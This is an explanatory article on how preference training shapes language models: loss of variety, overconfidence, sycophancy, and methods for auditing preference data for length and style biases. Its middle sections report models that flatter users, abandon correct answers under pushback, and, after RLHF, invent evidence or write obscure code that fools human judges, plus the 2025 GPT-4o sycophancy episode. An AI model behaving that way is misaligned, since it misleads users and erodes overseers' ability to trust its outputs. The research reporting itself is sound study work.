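The argument that typicality bias reduces variety starts from the ideal solution for RLHF, which multiplies an answer's starting probability, π₀, by e^(score/β). Suppose the score consists of the answer's true quality plus a bonus for typicality, α × log π₀. Since e^((α/β) × log π₀) is the same as π₀^(α/β), the answer's probability is then proportional to

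π₀^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β).

If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves the starting model's distribution raised to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. Any positive α has this effect, and a smaller β, which means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, strengthens it.

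Suppose a starting model can produce three equally good jokes. The table shows how often it would produce each one after ideal training with α = 0.57.

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 1, power of 1.57 | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| β = 0.1, power of 6.7 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% |

The last row, which looks like mode collapse, overstates the effect that the HelpSteer estimate implies. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For a joke of 20 tokens, the whole-answer figure is 20 times the average, so the matching α is about 0.03. With β at 0.1, the power is about 1.3, and the model would tell the three jokes 55%, 28% and 17% of the time. The power would be closer to 1 for longer answers.

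The derivation therefore shows the direction of the effect, but not that the effect is large. The policy would produce the same joke five times out of five only if the penalty were much weaker, the reward model exaggerated raters' preference for typical text, or something else also contributed. The derivation also treats the base model and the starting model as the same, although developers normally fine-tune the base model on example answers to get the starting model.

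### Which stage reduces variety?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared published versions of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, from each stage of its training. They had each version continue poems and measured how much the continuations of the same poem differed in meaning, on a scale up to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers and to 10.8% after DPO.

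Preference training therefore halved the remaining variety, but the larger drop in points came before it. Some of that first drop may be harmless, because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, and off-task answers can add to its variety. The second drop is easier to interpret because it was measured on the same model before and after DPO. But it isn't evidence about human raters, because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons in Tulu 3's preference data. The drop could come from an AI judge's preference for typical text or from DPO itself.

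Other studies agree more about the effects of preference training than about those of fine-tuning on example answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites an analysis by Liu in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After the full tuning, for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the answers all had essentially the same meaning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the dataset, and can correct a model whose answers vary too much. The large first drop in Tulu 3 may therefore reflect its particular example answers rather than a general rule.

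Model writing is also less varied within single texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a wider range of words and phrases than language models do. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, the ratio of different words to total words was 0.73 for human reviews and 0.57–0.70 for the models' reviews. This ratio normally falls as texts get longer, which could explain part of the gap. But Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest ratio despite writing the shortest reviews of the twelve models, so length isn't the whole explanation. Neither study compares models before and after preference training.

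Tuned models can still produce much of the variety they seem to have lost. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five answers and the probability of each, a technique they call verbalized sampling. With this prompt, Tulu 3 after DPO scored about 30% for variety in poems, two-thirds of the base model's score. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters gave pairs of jokes from other models 1.83 when the model wrote one joke at a time and 3.01 with verbalized sampling.

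The technique's success is only weak evidence for typicality bias, because the technique would help no matter what caused the collapse. Most of the improvement for jokes came from asking for five at once, which raised the rating to 2.93 without the probabilities. For poems and stories, asking for several at once helped much less, and adding the probabilities made a larger difference.

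## What do they do to a model's accuracy and confidence?

A model asked for the capital of Mauritania can answer "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". A model is well calibrated when the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right, so it should say "maybe" about questions it often gets wrong. Preference training could discourage this if raters mark down doubt. A reward model would then learn to score doubtful answers lower, and a policy tuned against that reward model would stop expressing doubt, even when it has good reason to. There is evidence for each of these steps, but it comes from different systems, and the main experiments on doubt used models from 2024 or earlier.

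### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from raters. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and used a hidden instruction to vary the style. For assertive responses, they told the model to write authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. For cautious responses, they told it to sound defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Another instruction asked for simple words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical terms.

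Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
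| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in three times as many cautious answers as assertive ones, but the researchers found errors in only half as many cautious answers as assertive ones. Complex language made little difference to the errors crowdworkers reported.

The researchers' own figures are rough because they checked only about 60 answers of each kind and knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, so tone wasn't the only difference. But crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious answers, even though fewer claims should have led them to report fewer.

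Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality and gave cautious answers the lowest scores. Across all answers, quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings, because a good answer may also seem more assertive. The cautious instruction also made models refuse 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and people dislike refusals.

### How a reward model scores doubt

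In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and the four public datasets used to train it, one of which was synthetic. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In paired comparisons, raters chose texts expressing doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts expressing certainty.

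These data are therefore skewed slightly against doubt, but not toward explicit certainty. The skew might not be a bias, because writers tend to hedge when they know less, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare equally correct texts.

The reward model's preference for certain over doubtful wording was much stronger than the preference in its training data. For questions about capital cities, it scored answers that began with phrases such as "I think it's". Plain wording scored 4.03 on average, certain wording 0.82 and doubtful wording −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 2.68 between certain and doubtful wording predicts that raters would choose the certain version 94% of the time, whereas the two were close to even in the training data.

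This comparison is loose because the training texts were mostly long answers and summaries, where one "perhaps" matters less than in a one-line answer. The answers the reward model scored also seem to have stopped before naming a city, so its scores may partly reflect how it treats unfinished sentences.

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions, asking each to express its confidence. The base model and the version fine-tuned on example answers used more expressions of doubt than of certainty. The version trained with RLHF did the reverse. Llama 2's chat models also expressed more certainty than its base models, though that comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of fine-tuning on examples. None of these models was trained against the OpenAssistant reward model, so the experiments don't trace a single preference from raters to a finished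 chatbot.

Of nine tuned chatbots from 2023, six used significantly more expressions of certainty than of doubt, but the smallest Llama 2 model and Claude Instant leaned toward doubt. Answers that sounded certain were right only 53% of the time, but that was better than the 32% for doubtful answers and the 25% expected from guessing.

People take plain statements as confident, so a model that simply drops "maybe" will sound confident and can mislead them without claiming certainty. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the openings of an AI agent's answers to hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on the agent about 90% of the time when the opening was plain, as often as when it expressed certainty, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it expressed doubt.

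False confidence can also keep harming people's decisions after it stops. In a longer version of the game, people learned after each round whether the agent had been right. One group saw five confident but wrong answers among the first 20. In later rounds, when the agent's wording was reliable again, this group made the right decision 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had instead seen five correct answers worded with doubt. The study recruited only 25 people for each group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

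### Confidence as a number

A stated confidence score can be changed without rewording the rest of an answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of answers from RewardBench and added a confidence score to each, chosen at random from 0–3 for one copy and 7–10 for the other. A reward model consistently scored the copy with the higher number above the other, whether the answer was the good or the bad one of its original pair. The scores implied by a model tuned with DPO were also consistently higher for that copy.

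Preference datasets rarely contain numeric confidence scores, so the models must have learned to prefer high scores from something else. They may have learned that raters dislike doubt. They may also have treated "Confidence: 9" like a high mark in a review, which would have little to do with how raters view doubt.

The effect on policies is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest. They found that published models stated high confidence more uniformly after preference training. They also say that ordinary PPO worsened calibration in their own experiments, as measured by expected calibration error. This is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, taken across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. But by their figures, PPO reduced this error for Llama-3-8B in 9 of 12 comparisons and usually made little difference for Mistral-7B.

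A model's calibration error can fall while the model remains overconfident. On school mathematics problems that Llama worked through step by step, PPO raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26. Both before and after training, the accuracy and the error add up to almost 1, as they would if the model claimed near-certainty every time. PPO apparently reduced the error by making the model more accurate, without making it better at recognising its mistakes.

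Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. In the first, PPO-M, developers make copies of the chosen and rejected answers with high and low stated confidence, and train the reward model further with the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

This teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains, and changes the reward to

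r + 2 × (r − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5),

with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 point above the recent average, the policy gains a further point for stating full confidence and loses one for stating none. For an answer 1 point below the average, the bonus and the penalty swap places.

On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama's calibration error was 0.17 after ordinary PPO, 0.12 after PPO-M and 0.05 after PPO-C. Accuracy stayed at about 77%, and the corrected models scored about as well as the ordinary one on general tests of chat ability.

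However, the model hardly improved at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer came with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one was 58% after ordinary PPO, 56% after PPO-M and 58% after PPO-C, where 50% would mean the confidence was uninformative. On this test, the corrections mainly lowered the model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Both corrections also treat raters' preference as a sign of correctness, so if raters chose a polished wrong answer, the model would learn to be confident about it.

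### Giving way to the user

A model can also express too little confidence by abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, which is a form of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The assistants also praised poems and arguments more when the user claimed to like them, and often repeated a user's mistake about who had written a poem.

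To find out whether human choices encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices with the others held fixed. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, so the data favour sycophancy only where agreement and truthfulness conflict.

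The researchers created such conflicts with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored several replies. The sycophantic reply was unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model preferred it to a bare correction 95% of the time. The model usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the sycophantic reply, but it scored the sycophantic reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers who weren't allowed to look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

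Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n with up to 32 answers reduced two forms of sycophancy, adopting the user's suggested answer and repeating the user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and give biased feedback. It was already somewhat sycophantic when that training began, so earlier stages had contributed.

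*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training. The base models mostly didn't drop an answer when the user objected, but every model with later training did. If the user named an alternative, most of these later models gave up answers they had been confident in as often as answers they had been unsure of. Some of the models with later training had only reached the stage of fine-tuning on example answers, so preference training is unlikely to be the only cause. Base models may keep their answers partly because they haven't learned to act as assistants.

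A model that changes its answer isn't always being sycophantic, since the user may be right. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research for not testing how people perceive the answers. This omission matters more for praise and tone, where what counts as flattery depends partly on the reader, than for cases where a model replaces a correct fact with a false one.

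### More approval without more accuracy

Preference training could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this by having people judge answers from before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through a freelancing site had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the story. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

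The researchers tuned the reading model against one of two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests people wrote in a pilot study. False approvals in the table are wrong answers that people judged correct, counted only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

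| Task and reward | Change in approval | People's mistaken judgements | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the reading task, the tuned models learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed people's tests but failed others.

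In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and disputed what the experiment shows. The training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate left too little information to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were not given the story, so they could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In the programming task, the code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

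Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the reward model based on Arena votes. Under roughly the original conditions, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story accounted for most of the gain.

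According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, since human evaluators often work without the full context. The critics re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But it is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers would try to give both models the text they need. It is better evidence of what happens when the reward can't depend on the truth.

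### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a public product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

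The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It calls its later, fuller explanation an early assessment. That explanation also lists changes to the model's memory and to the freshness of its data as possible contributors, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

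OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' reactions and later said this was the wrong decision.

Unlike an ordinary rater, a user who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up is the person being flattered. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers judged replies to someone else's misconception, so they had less reason to enjoy agreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters also judged replies to opinions that weren't their own, and they had no overall preference for sycophantic answers. The GPT-4o episode is therefore stronger evidence about feedback from users than about paid comparisons. If OpenAI's account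 is right, its other reward signals had been making the model less sycophantic.

### When preferences reward accuracy and doubt

Preference training has also made models more useful and sometimes more accurate. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised Llama 3's score on Arena-Hard from 10.0 to 14.6 and made it better at mathematics. Training with a reward model built from Arena votes raised the accuracy of Chandna and colleagues' model by 23 points when both models could read the story.

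Whether preference training discourages doubt depends on what raters can check. Suppose a doubtful answer scores 0 whether or not it is right. Raters who check the facts might give a confident answer 1 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. If the policy has a probability p of being right, confidence earns it an average of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2,

which is above 0 only when p is more than two thirds. The policy then scores best by expressing doubt whenever its chance of being right is lower than that. If raters can't tell right from wrong and give every confident answer 1, the policy scores best by always sounding confident. The reward model needs enough information to tell the difference too, or the raters' care in checking won't reach the policy.

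There is some evidence that people value honest expressions of doubt once they can see whether the answers were right. In Zhou and colleagues' game, when the agent's wording was reliable throughout, players learned within about 20 rounds to accept nearly all of its confident answers and almost none of its doubtful ones, and they made the right decision 97% of the time. But the players were deciding when to trust an answer, whereas raters decide which of two answers to reward. A rater who sees each answer once and never finds out whether it was right has no such chance to learn how reliable the wording is.

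A more accurate reward model could also reduce sycophancy considerably. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the one that scored highest. When Claude 2's reward model scored the replies, about 75% of the selected replies to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% under an ideal judge that always preferred truthful replies.

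## How can a dataset be tested for a suspected bias?

An auditor who suspects that a dataset favours long answers, bullet points or a confident tone can test for it in four ways. The weakest is to count how often answers with the feature win. A regression also adjusts for other differences between the answers. Counterfactual pairs contain two versions of an answer that differ in the feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. In blind relabelling, new judges compare the same pairs without seeing the original labels. All four tests require the auditor to name the suspected feature first.

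### Counting wins

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and in every pair one of the two is more correct.

| | Pairs | Raters chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more correct | 700 | 630 (90%) |
| Shorter answer is more correct | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 690 (69%) |

Longer answers have a raw win rate of 69%, which shows a skew toward them but not that raters prefer length. Raters who ignored length and picked the more correct answer six times in seven would choose the longer answer in 600 of the 700 pairs where it is more correct and in about 43 of the 300 where it is less correct, a win rate of 64%. Most of the skew could therefore exist without any preference for length.

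A raw win rate can also hide a bias. If the longer answer were more correct in only 300 pairs and the raters behaved as in the table, longer answers would win 41% of the time. An auditor who looked only at that figure would conclude that the raters prefer shorter answers.

Real win rates have the same ambiguity. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from comparisons that users make during ordinary chats. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

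### Adding a control for correctness

If the auditor knows which answer in each pair is more correct, a regression can estimate the effects of correctness and length together. The simplest version assumes that the two effects add up inside the logistic function:

P(longer answer chosen) = σ(length effect ± correctness effect),

with a plus sign where the longer answer is more correct and a minus sign where the shorter one is. The two rows of the example give two equations:

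length + correctness = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

length − correctness = ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39

The fitted coefficients are 1.79 for correctness and 0.41 for length. When two answers are equally correct, the correctness term is zero, so the estimated probability that raters prefer the longer one is σ(0.41), or 60%, instead of 69%. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 64%.

The 60% figure depends on the assumption that the two effects are additive. No pair in the example has two equally correct answers, so the figure is extrapolated from pairs where correctness differs. Two effects can fit any two percentages perfectly, so the perfect fit is no evidence for the assumption. An auditor could test the assumption by collecting pairs with equally correct answers and counting which answers are chosen.

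The estimated effect of length also includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany length and that the auditor left out of the regression. If the longer answers were more complete as well as more correct, some of the 0.41 may reflect a preference for completeness.

Errors in the control itself are easier to overlook. Suppose the person who judged correctness for the audit mislabeled a random 10% of the pairs. The regression would then estimate the preference for length at 65%. For the raters who ignore length, it would show a false preference of 58%. The faulty labels capture only part of the effect of correctness, and since the longer answer is usually the more correct one, the regression attributes some of the rest to length.

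### Style control on Arena

Arena has millions of votes but no record of which answers were correct. Its style control uses the identity of the models as a substitute. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced the method. An ordinary Arena ranking gives each model a strength, β, and fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Style control adds four terms:

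P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The features z are the differences between the two answers in number of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. The regression estimates the coefficients γ along with the strengths, and each coefficient measures how much its feature matters to voters. LMSYS calculates each difference as a proportion of the total, (A − B) / (A + B), and then normalises it. Before normalisation, a 20-token gap counts as 2% between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 33% between answers of 40 and 20.

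| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation ahead on length would beat an equally strong model's answer 56% of the time, and the same lead on lists would win 51% of the time. Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the estimated effect of lists, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. Leaving correctness out of the regression in the 1,000-pair example would similarly inflate the length effect to 0.80, about twice the right figure.

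The table shows how the controls changed some models' overall ranks in August 2024. Models whose scores are too close to separate can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

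With the controls, the top of the overall ranking didn't change, but two small models that had ranked alongside much larger ones dropped well below them. On prompts that Arena classes as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS says it rose substantially.

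A model's strength is a crude control for quality because it describes the model's average answer, not the specific answer being judged. A model may write at length about things it knows well and briefly about things it doesn't. Voters who cared only about content would then choose its longer answers more often, and the regression would show a preference for length. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. It calls the analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Until someone runs them, a length coefficient of 0.249 describes the votes well but doesn't measure how much voters would reward padding.

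Arena has since extended the method, and now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In April 2025 it announced a control for sentiment, but acknowledged that positive answers might also be better. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 it made the standard Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. A coefficient estimated from one kind of conversation may therefore be wrong for another.

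In May 2026, Arena added two terms for biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons midway through the conversation. In those votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did a model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. The new terms estimate both advantages so that neither counts toward a model's strength.

### Which differences should an auditor control for?

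Scale AI uses a similar regression with three features: length, the number of Markdown elements, and how long each answer took to load. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, from first place to fourth. Controlling for Markdown moved o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI had used o3's raw output, which often lacked formatting, so its original rank was partly a result of the set-up.

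Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before it answers, fell from second place to seventh.

That drop may be too large. Extended thinking takes time, and Scale AI found that it helped on harder prompts. If the extra reasoning makes answers both slower and better, controlling for loading time takes away some of the credit the model deserves. Controlling for length has the same problem when an answer is longer because it is more thorough. But leaving out a relevant difference can make a bias look too large, and the auditor can't tell from the votes alone which error is happening.

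### The same correction for AI judges

AlpacaEval's AI judge compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Early versions reported the raw win rate, which a policy could raise by writing longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices with terms for the two models, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. They then set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions. The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the policy if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

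The length term, which LMSYS quotes for comparison with its own, is

tanh((length_A − length_B) / standard deviation of that difference).

Tanh levels off at 1. A lead of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a lead of two gives 0.96, so the second standard deviation adds much less than the first. Arena's version measures the gap relative to the combined length of the two answers, while this one measures it relative to the typical gap in the data.

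Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo to answer either concisely or at length. Depending on the instruction, the raw win rate ranged from 23% to 64%, while the corrected rate ranged only from 42% to 52%. The correction therefore removes most, but not all, of what a policy could gain by being wordy.

They also found that the corrected ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, as the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence, because the Arena ranking had no style control at the time and its voters rewarded length too. The better agreement suggests that the correction removed the part of the judge's preference for length that exceeded the voters'. The corrected win rate still doesn't measure accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared AI judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

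### Changing one feature at a time

A regression can adjust only for differences that somebody measured. An auditor can avoid this limit by changing the suspected feature in an answer and asking for a new judgement, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. A difference in the judgements must then come from something the rewrite changed.

Rewriting an answer to change one feature also introduces other changes. A language model told to shorten an answer may also correct its spelling, smooth its phrasing and remove an odd symbol. This is why Bharadwaj's team compared two rewrites and left out the original answer. Reber and colleagues (2024) developed the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) to deal with this problem. They rewrite the answer to change a feature, rewrite the result to restore that feature, and compare the two rewrites.

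Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 for length and 0.6 for tidy phrasing, and a long, untidy answer scores 3.0.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, long and untidy | 3.0 |
| Rewrite, short and tidy | 3.0 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.2 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite, long and tidy | 3.2 + 0.4 = 3.6 |

Both rewrites are tidy, so the 0.4 difference between their scores is the true effect of length. Comparing only the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the reward model penalizes length, since the short version scores 0.2 higher.

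The method assumes that the second rewrite adds no side effects of its own. If it polished a long answer further and raised its score by another 0.1, the auditor would measure a length effect of 0.5 instead of 0.4. Auditors can reduce this error by also starting from short answers. In those pairs the short answer has been rewritten twice, so the extra polish raises its score and the auditor would measure 0.3. With equal numbers of long and short originals, the average is 0.4. Averaging doesn't remove side effects that always accompany the feature. If a rewriter lengthens answers by adding facts, every pair differs in content as well as length, and no comparison of its rewrites can isolate the effect of length.

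RATE measures how a reward model scores pairs of rewrites, and human raters could judge the same pairs. But the rewrites are new texts with no existing labels, so the method can't test the labels already in a dataset. If a reward model trained on the dataset favours the longer rewrite, that preference may have come from the raters, the base model, or a shortcut that the reward model learned but the raters didn't use.

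### Every style for right and wrong answers

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, varies style and correctness independently. Each prompt has a correct answer and an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues report that the incorrect answers in the chat section contain planted factual errors. For mathematics and code, the benchmark checks solutions against known results.

RM-Bench presents each prompt's correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three the styles match, in three the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in three it has the plainer one. Style is therefore uncorrelated with correctness, and the auditor doesn't need a regression to separate their effects. A reward model that always chose the more elaborate answer would be right every time in the second group and never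 in the third. RM-Bench reported in 2024 that leading reward models averaged 46.6% accuracy when style favoured the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing.

The two-effect formula from the 1,000-pair example also applies here. The ordinary reward model in *DynaCF* was 91.3% accurate when style favoured the correct answer and 41.3% accurate when it favoured the wrong one. From these figures, the formula gives an effect of 1.00 for correctness and 1.35 for style. It also predicts 73% accuracy when the styles match, close to the observed 74.4%. Roughly, then, changing from a plainer to a more elaborate style had a larger effect on this reward model than changing from a wrong answer to a right one.

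Wu and Aji used much the same design with human raters, varying errors and length independently. Such designs give clear results because the researchers decide in advance which answers are wrong. However, the planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones models make by themselves.

### Tracing a bias to individual labels

An existing dataset can have hundreds of thousands of pairs, so people need to know which labels to recheck. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for labels that push a reward model toward favoring long or sycophantic responses.

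An influence function estimates what would happen to a model if one training example counted slightly more. Min and colleagues first collected a small validation set of pairs in which the chosen answer was both helpful and short. For each training pair i, they then estimated

influence = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ.

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the direction in the model's parameters in which pair i's loss rises fastest, ∇L is the equivalent for the total loss on the validation set, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive influence means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse at recognising good short answers. For a language model, H is far too large to invert, so the researchers approximated it. They also compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

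They first tested the method on biases they had planted. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer. They flipped 4.17% of the labels in a second copy to favour the more sycophantic answer. Given one flipped and one untouched label at random, the method assigned the flipped label the higher influence 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and other statistical detectors reached about 60%. At the same false-alarm rate, the method also found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did, by about 5 percentage points for length and 15 for sycophancy.

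Fifty validation pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the researchers took the pairs from HelpSteer2 instead, the figure dropped to 62%.

Flipped labels may be easier to find than real mistakes, so Min's team also applied the length version to the original labels. People then checked the 100 labels with the most harmful influence and 100 random ones.

| | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
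|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method finds bad labels at more than three times the rate of random selection, but 38 of the labels it flagged were correct. The validation set contains only pairs in which the short answer was better, so the method can also count a correct label as harmful if it favours a long answer. Deleting every flagged label would remove some of the evidence that long answers are sometimes better.

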